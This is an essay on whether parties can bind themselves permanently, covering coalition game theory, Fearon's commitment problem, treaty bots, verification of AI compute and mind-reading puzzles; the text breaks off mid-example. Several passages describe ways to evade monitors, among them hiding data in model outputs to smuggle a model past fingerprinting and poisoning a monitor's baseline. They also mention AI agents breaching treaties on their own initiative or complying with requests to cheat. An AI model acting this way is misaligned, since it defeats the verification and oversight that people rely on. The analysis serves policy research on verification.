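# Binding commitments and the stability of alliances: can parties commit forever, and what follows if they can

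## The question and the argument

An alliance is a group of parties who act together in a conflict or for their defence. Alliances shift because a member can usually leave when somebody else offers better terms. How such groups form and break up is a subject of its own in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Ray and Vohra's survey *Coalition Formation* (2015) describes players who band together, disband and re-form "in shifting alliances". Scholars of international relations find the same difficulty in treaties, because there is no authority above the states to enforce them.

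What would change if parties could permanently bind themselves to one another and prove it, for instance by letting others inspect their minds? One answer is that alliances would stop shifting, and the alliances that existed when this became possible would determine who gets what from then on.

### Three powers and one prize

Suppose three equally strong powers, A, B and C, contest a prize worth 100 a year. Any two can take it from the third, but guarding it costs the pair 12 a year, which leaves them 88. A power on its own gets nothing. If all three agree on a division, nobody has to guard the prize and they share the full 100.

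Suppose A and B ally first and split the prize, taking 44 each. C has nothing, so it gains even if it offers B 50 to change sides and keeps only 38. A now has nothing, so it offers C 45 and keeps 43. B, now left out, offers A 44 and keeps 44, which returns the three powers to the original alliance and split.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take the prize | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| C wins B over | 0 | 50 | 38 |
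| A wins C over | 43 | 0 | 45 |
| B wins A back | 44 | 44 | 0 |

At every step, both members of the new pair are better off than they were just before, so neither has a reason to refuse if they consider only the bid itself.

It might seem that the powers could escape by bringing everyone in. Game theorists call any set of parties acting together a coalition, and the set of all of them the grand coalition. The core is the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by breaking away. For a division of the 100 to lie in the core, each pair must receive at least the 88 that it could get by leaving. Writing the shares as x with the power's letter:

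x_A + x_B ≥ 88, x_B + x_C ≥ 88, x_A + x_C ≥ 88.

Adding the three conditions counts every share twice, so the shares must total at least 264/2 = 132. Only 100 is available, so the core is empty. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* gives the general form of the example. If every pair is worth a and all three together are worth b, the core is empty whenever b is less than 3a/2.

The shortfall is large. However the powers divide the 100, the two with the smallest shares hold at most 66⅔ between them, so some pair can always gain a combined 21⅓ or more by leaving. Under the equal division, each power gets 33⅓, but any two could leave and take 44 each. For the equal division to be safe, guarding the prize would have to cost a pair at least 33⅓ a year instead of 12.

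The example is so unstable because every power is replaceable. If B and C could not take the prize without A, any division that gave B and C at most 12 each and A the rest would be in the core. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on bargaining among countries, gives the classical result that in games where a coalition wins either the whole surplus or nothing, the core is empty unless some party is indispensable.

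An empty core means that no division is safe, but the powers need not cycle through the table above for ever. Ray points out that the core is defined by whether a group gains from its own move, regardless of what others will do next. B gains 6 by joining C, then loses everything when C leaves, so a far-sighted B might stay with A for 44. But once players reason through chains of moves, it is unclear which chain they should expect, and Ray regards this as a serious weakness in the standard concepts. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, looked for agreements that withstand defection by groups as well as individuals, and found that when the core is empty only a two-player coalition can form. The theorem does not carry over directly, because that model has no side payments, whereas A, B and C can divide the prize as they like. It does suggest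 that two against one is the natural outcome of such a contest, though it does not identify which two would ally.

### Commitment and the commitment problem

A, B and C cannot give up the option of leaving. A commitment is an act by which a party removes or penalises some of its own later options, so that it will do what it said. An army that burns the bridge behind it removes the option of retreat, and a state that deposits money it will forfeit if it leaves a treaty penalises the option of leaving. A commitment is credible when others believe it because they can see that the party will carry it out. A vow can bind the person who made it without being credible, and it is then no help to a partner who cannot tell that it binds. A binding agreement is one that no signatory can break alone.

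An agreement is self-enforcing when each member does better by staying than by leaving, even with no outside enforcement. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) give an example with two rivals. If both know how strong each side is, and neither gains by striking first, they can divide a disputed resource in proportion to their strength. War is costly, so each prefers its share to a fight, and the division holds without a treaty. This does not work for the three powers, because when two of them reach an agreement, the third has nothing to lose and can always offer more to whichever member has the smaller share.

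The standard account of what goes wrong between states in such cases comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things of value, so there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why they fail to reach it. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reason to exaggerate them. Another is the commitment problem, in which "mutually preferable bargains are unattainable" because at least one state would later gain by breaking the terms and nothing would stop it. Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, but found that explanation less convincing.

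Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated interaction often sustains cooperation, but it does not solve the problem here, because the one who trusts first may not survive to retaliate.

A numerical example shows the connection with the three powers. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and whichever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to either side, so each state must receive at least 60 to leave the other alone. Together they need 120, but only 100 is available. Yet both would do better with an even split, which gives each of them 50, than with a war that they start at the same time with even odds, which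 is worth only 40 to each. In Fearon's general condition, no peaceful division is self-enforcing when the advantage of striking first (the difference between a state's chance of winning if it attacks and its chance if it waits) exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages this large were rare, and that smaller ones mostly make war more likely by narrowing the range of workable bargains.

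A commitment problem can also arise when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon's remaining case is a shift in power between the two sides. Powell (2006) later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such shifts underlie all of Fearon's cases.

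The three powers have a commitment problem of their own. If they keep changing partners and each spends a third of the time as the outsider, each averages 29⅓ a year. A permanent equal division would give each of them 33⅓. All three prefer the permanent division, but it fails because any two could raise their shares to 44 each by breaking it. Together, the three lose 12 a year because they cannot commit.

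### The argument

Now suppose A and B can bind themselves. At the first step in the table, they make their alliance permanent, at 44 each, and show C that they have done so. C has no reason to offer B 50, because B can no longer accept it, so the bidding never starts. A and B each collect 44 every year while C collects nothing, and this is only because A and B found each other first.

Generalised, the argument has four premises:

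1. Parties could bind themselves permanently and prove it.
2. Alliances so bound would not change.
3. Parties would choose to bind themselves.
4. A fixed pattern of alliances would settle the outcome.

The conclusion is that reliable commitment leads to lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Without the premise about choice, the argument shows at most that lock-in would be possible.

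*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes a closely related argument about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It argues that two countries could make a treaty binding indefinitely by giving AGI systems the goal of enforcing it. Each country would have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot on both sides was loyal to the treaty. This would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. The essay adds that both sides would probably want some treaties enforced this way, though not necessarily everlasting ones, to avoid the losses of war and economic conflict.

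It is less obvious than the example suggests that anyone could bind themselves in the required way. One branch of game theory assumes that they can. Ray (2007) writes of this assumption in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*: "Just how it is binding is not really up for discussion." Mind-reading may not solve the problem, because the states in Fearon's models already "understand each other's motivations perfectly" and still cannot make a deal, because each sees that the other will later gain by breaking its word. Agreements between great powers are also hard to enforce. As Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) acknowledges, sanctions and a bad reputation cannot deter a state that could take nearly everything by defecting.

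Bound alliances might still change, because a binding agreement stops one signatory from leaving alone but may still let the signatories agree together to change or extend it. A and B, bound at 44 each, waste 12 a year guarding the prize. If they admitted C on terms of 48, 48 and 4, all three would gain. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models players who repeatedly form and dissolve binding agreements and share the gains from each new one. In that model, no arrangement short of the grand coalition is permanent, and with three players the grand coalition forms with probability one. If the model is realistic, binding a pair might be a step towards another arrangement.

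The example gives parties reasons both to bind themselves early and to wait. A power that waits risks being the outsider forever, which is a strong reason to hurry. But a party that signs early gives up whatever it would have learned by waiting. Forethought weighs that loss against the fact that some bargains are available only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Parties can also bind themselves to demands as well as to partners. Baliga and Sjöström, following the economist Thomas Schelling, note that the side that commits first to a firm position can win the bargain, and that two sides that commit to incompatible positions at the same time may end up at war. If A, B and C each swore never to accept less than 50, no pair could form and no three-way agreement would be possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems,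 raises the same worry about such systems in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

The last premise, that fixed alliances would settle the outcome, looks true in the example largely because the example holds everything else constant. The three powers are equally strong every year, the prize is always worth 100, and a pair always beats an outsider. If C grew strong enough that A and B together could no longer hold the prize, the outcome would change even if their alliance were permanent. Much also depends on which alliances the parties fix, since two permanent opposed blocs would still have a prize to fight over. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties with full information who can sign binding agreements will not pass up gains they could share, which would lead A, B and C to a single treaty and the full 100. Ray disputes this, arguing that bargaining over who signs with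 whom can itself go wrong and leave society divided into opposed blocs, even when every agreement is certain to hold once made.

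## What it takes to bind oneself permanently

In the example, A and B made their alliance permanent and C simply believed them. Real powers would have to do five things to reach that position, and a device that achieves one of them may not help with the others.

- Complete terms. A and B promise to guard the prize together and split it equally. That leaves open what happens if the prize doubles in value, if an earthquake leaves B unable to guard its side, or if a fourth power appears. The parties need either an answer to every such case or an agreed way of finding one.
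- Proof. C will keep making offers to B until it can see that B is unable to accept. A needs the same evidence, or it will hold forces back in case B leaves.
- Constancy. B's government has to keep the promise even after it has come to regret it.
- Succession. B's next government has to keep a promise that it never made.
- Enforcement. If B tries to leave anyway, something has to stop it or make it pay.

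Within a country, courts meet most of these requirements. A judge fills the gaps in a contract, the contract binds a company whoever runs it, and the state can seize the assets of a company that breaks it. States have no such court. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether competition or deliberate choice will shape the long-run future, Assadi considers what might take its place.

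### Three degrees of bindingness

Agreements also differ in who can end them. The weakest kind is one that either party can leave on its own. Signing such a pact changes nothing for A and B, because C still offers B 50 and B still leaves.

Under a binding agreement, B needs A's consent to leave, because only mutual release can end the pact. C would gain nothing by buying that consent, because B will not leave for less than 44, A will not release B for less than 44, and B and C together would have only 88 to pay both amounts. The pact is therefore safe against any bid to replace one of the partners, but A and B can still agree to enlarge it by admitting C.

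An irrevocable agreement also rules out admitting new members, unless the original terms provide for it. A and B would spend 12 a year on guards forever, although all three powers would prefer that they stop. If C grew so strong that guarding the prize cost 110 a year, A and B would together lose 10 a year and could not end the pact even if both agreed to.

Complete terms matter much more when an agreement is irrevocable, because the signatories cannot release each other to fix gaps they find later. But irrevocability gives them some protection from blackmail, since an outsider gains nothing by threatening them into releasing each other. They could also make only part of the pact irrevocable, such as a promise never to attack each other, and leave the division of the prize open to amendment.

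### Automatic devices, deposits and hostages

The simplest commitment devices act automatically. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves and cites as one precedent the control system that the Soviet Union presumably built to launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone, with minimal human involvement. Such a system cannot reconsider, and it works the same way whoever is in power. Outsiders can also understand it if they are told about it, but the Soviet government apparently told them very little, which left them without proof that the system existed.

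An automatic device simple enough for an outsider to understand cannot represent most of the contracts that parties would want, and it handles unforeseen events badly. The essay cites occasions when weather anomalies nearly set off a nuclear launch. If A and B mined the prize to explode whenever either side's troops left their posts, C would understand the arrangement at once, but a flood that drove the troops out would also set off the mines.

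According to the essay, crude devices are likely to suit threats better than cooperation, because a threat may consist of a single destructive act. Cooperation has the advantage when commitments are more complicated, because partners have a reason to go through a long process of checking each other's promises, while the target of a threat has no reason to help the threatener prove that it is serious.

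A deposit makes leaving expensive but not impossible. Assadi reports a proposal by Jon Hovi and co-authors that environmental treaties should require each signatory to place a large sum in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays it out only on agreed conditions. A country that broke the treaty would lose money it had already handed over, so the other signatories would not have to rely on it to pay a fine voluntarily. Assadi argues that deposits would in principle suit peace treaties just as well.

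The deposit could have to be very large. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, and B expects any new alliance with C to last. C's offer of 50 would give B an extra 6 a year, worth 6/0.05 = 120 today, so a deposit of slightly more than 120 would deter B from accepting. But if C were willing to keep almost nothing, it could offer B nearly 88, an extra 44 a year, worth 44/0.05 = 880. To rule out every possible offer, B would have to deposit 880, the full value of its share of the pact.

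A deposit works well across changes of government, because a new government stands to lose the same money as the old one. But it needs a judge to decide whether B has broken the terms, and a holder that neither side can bully. Decentralised cryptographic escrow services might one day serve as the holder. Assadi notes that they already exist, though people typically use them for ransomware and other business that legitimate financial institutions do not allow. Even a perfectly secure service would depend on somebody to report whether B's troops had left.

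A fixed sum also deters less if the stakes grow. A hostage, meaning something valuable that the other side can destroy if its owner breaks a promise, may hold its value better. The online essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a deal in which allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan keep supplying the United States with AI chips in return for continued access to its best AI. The allies fear that the US would no longer need them once it had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The essay, which credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, suggests that the allies should hold kill switches over US data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the US withdrew access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

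This hostage has an advantage over money because, as AI made the US more powerful, losing the data centres would hurt it more, even as it became more tempted to abandon its allies. But the switch has to work when the US betrays them, which is when the US would be most able to disable it or rely on other data centres that have no switch. The arrangement also binds only the US. Allies who held the switch could threaten to use it unless the US gave them better terms, so they would need to make a commitment too.

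### Machines that enforce a treaty

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) call AI systems that would enforce permanent treaties "treaty bots". They think a treaty bot would often need at least human-level general intelligence. A machine that intelligent could enforce agreements that require judgement and would be hard to write as legal contracts, such as a promise to divide the prize fairly as circumstances change. Exact digital copying would solve the problem of succession for the enforcer, because each copy would have the same goals as the original.

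Proving to the other side that a commitment will hold is harder. Two powers that distrust each other could build the bot together and make it transparent to both, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side cannot detect subtle vulnerabilities planted by the other. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, which makes it less likely that the designer can hide anything. This fails if the less skilled side cannot build a bot good enough for the job. Both methods are therefore weakest when one side is far ahead in technology, which is also when the weaker side most needs the other's promise to hold.

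Assadi doubts that rivals working on a joint engineering project could safely assume neither had subverted it. He cites a programming contest in which entrants wrote arms-control software that looked harmless to expert readers but was secretly rigged. States could spend years testing a treaty bot, but a machine with human-level judgement would also offer many more places to hide a flaw. Assadi concludes that it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

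A less ambitious proposal leaves each state in charge of its own machines. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, describes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. It concentrates on treaties about AI but suggests the same method could extend to alliance guarantees. If such agents did much of B's military and intelligence work, B could not use them to betray A.

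The article argues that ordinary AI agents would make governments' promises less credible than they are now. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. An agent that is loyal only to its government has none of these restraints. It might also break a treaty on its own initiative because it judged that the government would benefit, and other states would find it hard to tell whether the government had ordered the breach. The article cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

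Treaty-following agents would handle unforeseen cases by interpreting the treaty's text, much as lawyers do. They could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. Because the restriction would be built into the agent, human inspectors would have less need to examine a state's use of AI, which matters to states that want to protect their secrets. The article suggests that such agents could make promises to share the future benefits of AI nearly irrevocable.

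A government that regretted a treaty might retrain the AI agents that follow it, replace them, or give their task to soldiers. Outsiders might also hijack the agents with deceptive inputs. Unless something prevents all this, treaty-following agents guard against casual and deniable breaches much better than against a government that has decided to leave.

The AI-enforced treaty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* is meant to close this gap. Both countries' military and law-enforcement machines would obey the treaty, and would watch for and stop any attempt to build machines that did not. In disputed cases, they would defer to a central AI whose goal was to enforce the text. The parties would keep copies of this AI in several places, and could reload the original to check that later versions, which learn and change, still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning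 the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

In principle, this meets every requirement except proof. The essay on middle powers describes what proof would involve if the US adopted a superintelligence that refuses to help it crush its allies. The promise would be binding only if the US could not attack them however hard it tried, whether by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the data centres. The US would have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently. An ally could not verify this just by inspecting how the developers had trained the AI, because the ally would also have to know that no combination of humans and other AIs could overpower it. The essay compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. It expects any real transfer of power to be gradual, with no clear point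 after which humans could no longer take back control. If so, there would be no particular date on which A and B could show C that their pact had become permanent.

### Altering one's own motives

A party could also bind itself by changing what it wants, rather than by arranging for something else to restrain it. Forethought expects that digital people, whose beliefs and preferences would exist as code or numerical weights, could edit them precisely, and that advances in neuroscience might eventually let biological people do the same. It imagines a religious zealot who chooses to be certain of a faith regardless of any evidence, and an extremist who makes their preference for one political party irrevocable to show how loyal they are. Such a change could last because someone who wants to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, has no motive to reverse it.

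If B's ruler came to value the alliance with A for its own sake, C's offer of 50 would not be tempting, and A would not need a deposit from B. Loyalty also works better than a written text in unforeseen cases, because a loyal ally can ask what would help its partner. But if A split into two states after a civil war, the ruler's loyalty might not determine which one to support.

Succession is a bigger problem, because altering the ruler does not bind the state. Ministers who had not altered themselves could depose a ruler who had. To prevent this, B would have to alter everyone with a say in the matter and then control their successors' motives. Forethought thinks such control could become possible, because most future beings will probably be AIs whose designers choose their preferences.

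Proof would require reading the altered mind, and even a perfect reading might not be enough. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent could secretly set something in motion before modifying itself. B's ruler might order a general to attack A the following year, then become sincerely loyal and pass every inspection.

Bostrom and Shulman count the "stable adoption of promises and commitments" among the benefits of being able to modify minds, but also describe several dangers. People may make a mistaken change that also removes their wish to undo it. Employers, religious authorities, political movements or friends may press them to adopt extreme loyalties, which could drive factions into ever more exaggerated commitments and into conflict with one another. Governments may force loyalty on their subjects.

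One proposed safeguard is to let an earlier saved copy of a digital mind observe the effects of a change and approve or veto it. This would protect people from mistakes, but it conflicts with permanent commitment, because nobody could rely on a new loyalty to last while the earlier copy could still veto it.

Set against the five requirements, the devices compare as follows.

| Device | Complete terms | Proof | Constancy | Succession | Enforcement |
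|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic device | Simple cases only | Good, if disclosed | Strong | Strong | Strong, for simple acts |
| Deposit | Needs a judge | Good | Up to the sum at stake | Up to the sum at stake | Up to the sum at stake |
| Kill switch | Left to its holder | Good, while it demonstrably works | Up to the value of the target | Up to the value of the target | Up to the value of the target |
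| Treaty bot | Good, if capable enough | Doubtful between rivals | Strong, if nobody can disable it | Strong, if nobody can disable it | Depends on the force it controls |
| Treaty-following agents | By legal interpretation | Partial | Weak, if the state can retrain them | Weak, if the state can retrain them | Agents refuse, but others may not |
| AI enforcement in both armed forces | Good | Very hard | Strong | Strong | Strong |
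| Altered motives | Mostly good | Requires reading minds | Strong | Weak | Not needed while the loyalty lasts |

### What others can verify about conduct

Deposits and kill switches are useful only if a party can tell when its partner has broken a promise. Much recent work on this problem concerns possible agreements on AI, where the main task is to check how a country uses its computer chips.

States may refuse inspection to protect their secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange, in which each side had data to protect. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial AI models, but would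 not rely on it to guard state secrets against a determined great power.

For those cases, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A state would do its computing at home, on hardware that produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the data. If challenged, it would bring the data to the centre, where the fingerprint would expose any substitution.

Such schemes seem to require a machine that both sides trust, and Assadi doubts they could build one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way round this. A device would sit on a data centre's cables and fingerprint all content entering or leaving. Each side would supply some of the components and monitor the other side's through optical splitters, which passively copy a beam of light. When the device needs a random number, each side would commit to a value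 before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. An inspector could then demand the data behind a random sample of fingerprints. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this.

The design still needs a working demonstration, and Cankaya and colleagues identify a serious leak. An operator could hide information in the small random variations of an AI model's output. By their worst-case estimate, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster this way in under three days. The approach is hard to extend to a treaty bot. Both sides can check a fingerprint because they know exactly what the calculation should produce, but they have no such check on a machine's judgment of whether B has been a faithful ally.

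Inspectors can also monitor chips from the outside. Power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took on an easier task, checking only whether the current a chip draws matches the work its operator has declared. In tests on a single chip, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. When Kimpson ran it as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

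The method depends on a baseline recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It also raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the inspector.

None of this helps with chips that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that inspectors could find most sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, mainly because satellites can see the cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks unremarkable. Even a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection if its owner actively hides it. This is a particular problem for a permanent agreement because better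 algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system requires. Detection methods that were adequate when the parties signed could later become inadequate.

Detecting a breach is also different from preventing one. The mechanisms in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a detected violation. Records of conduct show only what a party has done so far, so A could not know from even a perfect record how B will respond to C's next offer. The gap between detection and prevention matters more when a breach does its damage quickly. If a forbidden training run takes months, an alarm within three seconds leaves plenty of time to respond, but Fearon's gunslingers would have no time.

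## Whether mind-reading would make promises credible

A cannot be sure from B's past conduct how B will respond to C's next offer, so A might try to examine how B decides. Mind-reading is any method that lets others reliably inspect a party's intentions or decision process. It might be a brain scan, a study of an AI system's internal workings, or knowing someone well enough to tell when they are lying.

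### Why it can pay to be readable

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who asks why people should keep an agreement when they would gain more by breaking it. Hobbes replies that people without a government need allies to survive, and that nobody will knowingly accept an ally who reasons like the Foole. This reply works only if others find out how the Foole reasons, because a Foole who hides his reasoning gets the alliance's protection and can still betray it when he would gain by doing so.

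Suppose A and B have promised to defend each other, and each must decide whether to keep the promise without seeing what the other does. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 40, 40 | 0, 60 |
| A breaks its promise | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 by breaking its promise, and the same is true of B. So both break their promises and get 20 each, although they would have got 40 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mintoff notes in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) that Hobbes's state of nature is commonly read as one.

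In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) answers the Foole by asking which kind of agent it is best to be. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves it best at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with others who are disposed to do the same. It first estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and it keeps its side only if it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated.

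If everyone could see everyone's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and get 40 each, while straightforward maximisers would never get more than 20. If all dispositions were hidden, straightforward maximisers would do better. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out that states may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

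How accurate the reading must be depends on how common constrained maximisers are. Let r be their share of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it falls for the deception with probability q. In all other cases, both sides break their promises. The average payoffs are then:

constrained maximiser: 20 + 20rp − 20(1 − r)q

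straightforward maximiser: 20 + 40rq

Everyone starts from the 20 that mutual betrayal yields. A constrained maximiser gains 20 more when it cooperates with one of its own kind and loses 20 when somebody deceives it, while each successful deception earns a straightforward maximiser an extra 40. Constraint therefore pays when

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, constraint is advantageous only if the chance that constrained people recognise each other (p) is more than three times the chance that they are deceived (q). If only a tenth is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q. With p at 80 per cent and q at 20 per cent, constraint is advantageous only if more than a third of the population is already constrained.

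A thesis by Murray applies the same 80 per cent accuracy, which Murray admits is arbitrary, to a tournament with several kinds of cooperator. When players read each other perfectly, those who cooperate with wary partners and exploit trusting ones score highest, with 56. Players who cooperate with anyone willing to cooperate score 54. At 80 per cent accuracy, the second group wins by 51.6 to 51.2, because exploiting trusting players requires finer judgement about who is trusting. Straightforward maximisers score 42 in both cases, but Murray's method takes points from the victims of deception without giving any to the deceivers. Crediting the deceivers would add about six points, but they would still be behind.

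These results describe large populations, but A and B are only two parties. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works for a single newcomer among people who simply follow fixed rules. When two rational parties meet, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. Under the payoffs above, if A is constrained, B averages 36 by being constrained and 28 by being straightforward. If A is straightforward, B averages 16 by being constrained and 20 by being straightforward. Each therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so mutual distrust can sustain itself even though both can read minds fairly well.

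In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions serve as commitments, and explained how other people might see a person's dispositions. In one example, a thief is thinking of stealing a $200 briefcase from an owner who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief will steal it if he thinks the owner would only weigh the money, but not if he can see that the owner has a temper. Guilt does the same for promises, because it makes cheating unpleasant even when nobody would find out. People who visibly feel guilt are attractive partners, and the signal is credible because few people can blush at will.

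Some evidence suggests that people can read such signals. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers talked for half an hour and then played a single prisoner's dilemma. They predicted better than chance who would cooperate. Frank still did not expect honest people to displace cheats entirely. Checking takes effort, and where nearly everyone is honest, few people bother, so cheats prosper until checking becomes worthwhile again. An alliance might have the same problem. After a century without a betrayal, A might see little reason to keep scanning.

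### Intending now what one will later have reason not to do

A visible disposition is useful only if the party can have it. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises a doubt about whether the party can. An eccentric billionaire offers somebody a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable mind-reading device will check the intention at midnight, and the money will arrive the next morning, hours before the time for drinking. The winner keeps it whether or not they drink.

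Kavka ruled out tricks such as hypnosis, or a side bet that would make it costly not to drink. Without them, he argued, the money is very hard to win. By the afternoon it will either have arrived or not, so drinking will bring only illness. Anyone considering the offer tonight can see this, and people cannot intend to do something they expect to have no reason to do, however much they would gain from intending it.

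B faces a similar problem. Suppose A will ally with B only if a scan shows that B's ruler intends to refuse every offer from C. B gets 44 a year if it passes the scan and nothing if it stays outside the alliance, so it has a strong reason to form the intention. But once the alliance exists and C offers 50, refusing will cost B 6 a year. If the ruler foresees this and cares only about B's income, Kavka's argument implies that the ruler cannot form the intention. A perfect scanner will report that the intention is missing, and A will know that it cannot rely on B's promise.

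In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier replied to this kind of puzzle by proposing that a rational agent should carry out a plan as long as doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because being a millionaire with a day's illness is better than being neither rich nor ill. So does refusing C, because 44 is better than nothing. Critics object that by the afternoon the money is in the bank whether or not the agent drinks, so a comparison with never having made the plan is no longer relevant to the choice.

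Even if Gauthier is right, the loyalty he defends has limits. If the burden of guarding the prize came to exceed the prize's value, B would be worse off than if it had never allied, and under the test it could leave. A scan of a ruler who followed Gauthier's rule would show a partner who resists better offers but may leave when the alliance becomes a net loss.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why anyone would keep a constrained disposition after getting its benefits. Suppose A must move first and sends its army to defend B because it can see that B is disposed to return the favour. Once the army has arrived, B has received everything the disposition could bring it, so B gains by dropping the disposition if it can. A can foresee this, so the disposition reassures A only if B cannot drop it.

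MacIntosh considers two ways in which a disposition could last. A mechanism might force B to cooperate whatever B wants when the time comes, or B's wants might change so that keeping its word to A becomes its strongest preference. MacIntosh thinks the second account fits better with Gauthier's claim that people cooperate voluntarily. In either case, B would have to commit itself before the scan, by constraining its later actions or changing its own motives. Mind-reading could then prove to A that the commitment exists, which is a large part of what A lacks, but it could not create the commitment.

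A sincere and lasting motive would answer Kavka, since a ruler who loves the alliance has a reason to refuse C. But a scan shows only what the ruler is like on the day of the scan. Over the next ten years the ruler may convert to another religion, fall ill, or learn that A has been mistreating B's citizens abroad. To predict the effect of such events, A would have to simulate the ruler's mind and everything that would happen to it. A could instead repeat the scan every year, but it would then have a series of one-year promises, and the ruler could change sides the day after passing a scan.

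Self-deception is harder to deal with. The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that people deceive themselves partly to deceive others, since someone who believes a falsehood shows no signs of lying. Reliable scans would increase the reward for self-deception. A ruler who expected a scan could avoid hearing C's terms beforehand and dwell on A's virtues until the loyalty felt real. A would need to know how the ruler would react to an actual offer, which the ruler might not know either. A could test this with a fake offer from C, but the test would work only if the ruler believed the offer was genuine.

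A ruler may also pass the scan honestly and then leave office. Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, during a war against Frederick the Great of Prussia. A scan a month earlier would have shown that she was a determined enemy of Frederick. Her successor, Peter III, admired him, made peace within months and became his ally. To protect itself against this, A would have to scan every successor, and something would have to prevent those who failed from taking power.

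### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what completely transparent parties could achieve. Their models replace people with programs, which avoids Kavka's difficulty because a program that controls the decision follows its code, whereas a person can form an intention and later ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that transparent agents may be better off if they can adopt irrevocable rules of action than if they always follow the intentions they have at the time.

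The simplest result is Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004). Each player submits a computer program that will make the choice, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a version in which the program, here called Match, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A submits Match in the dilemma above, the results are as follows.

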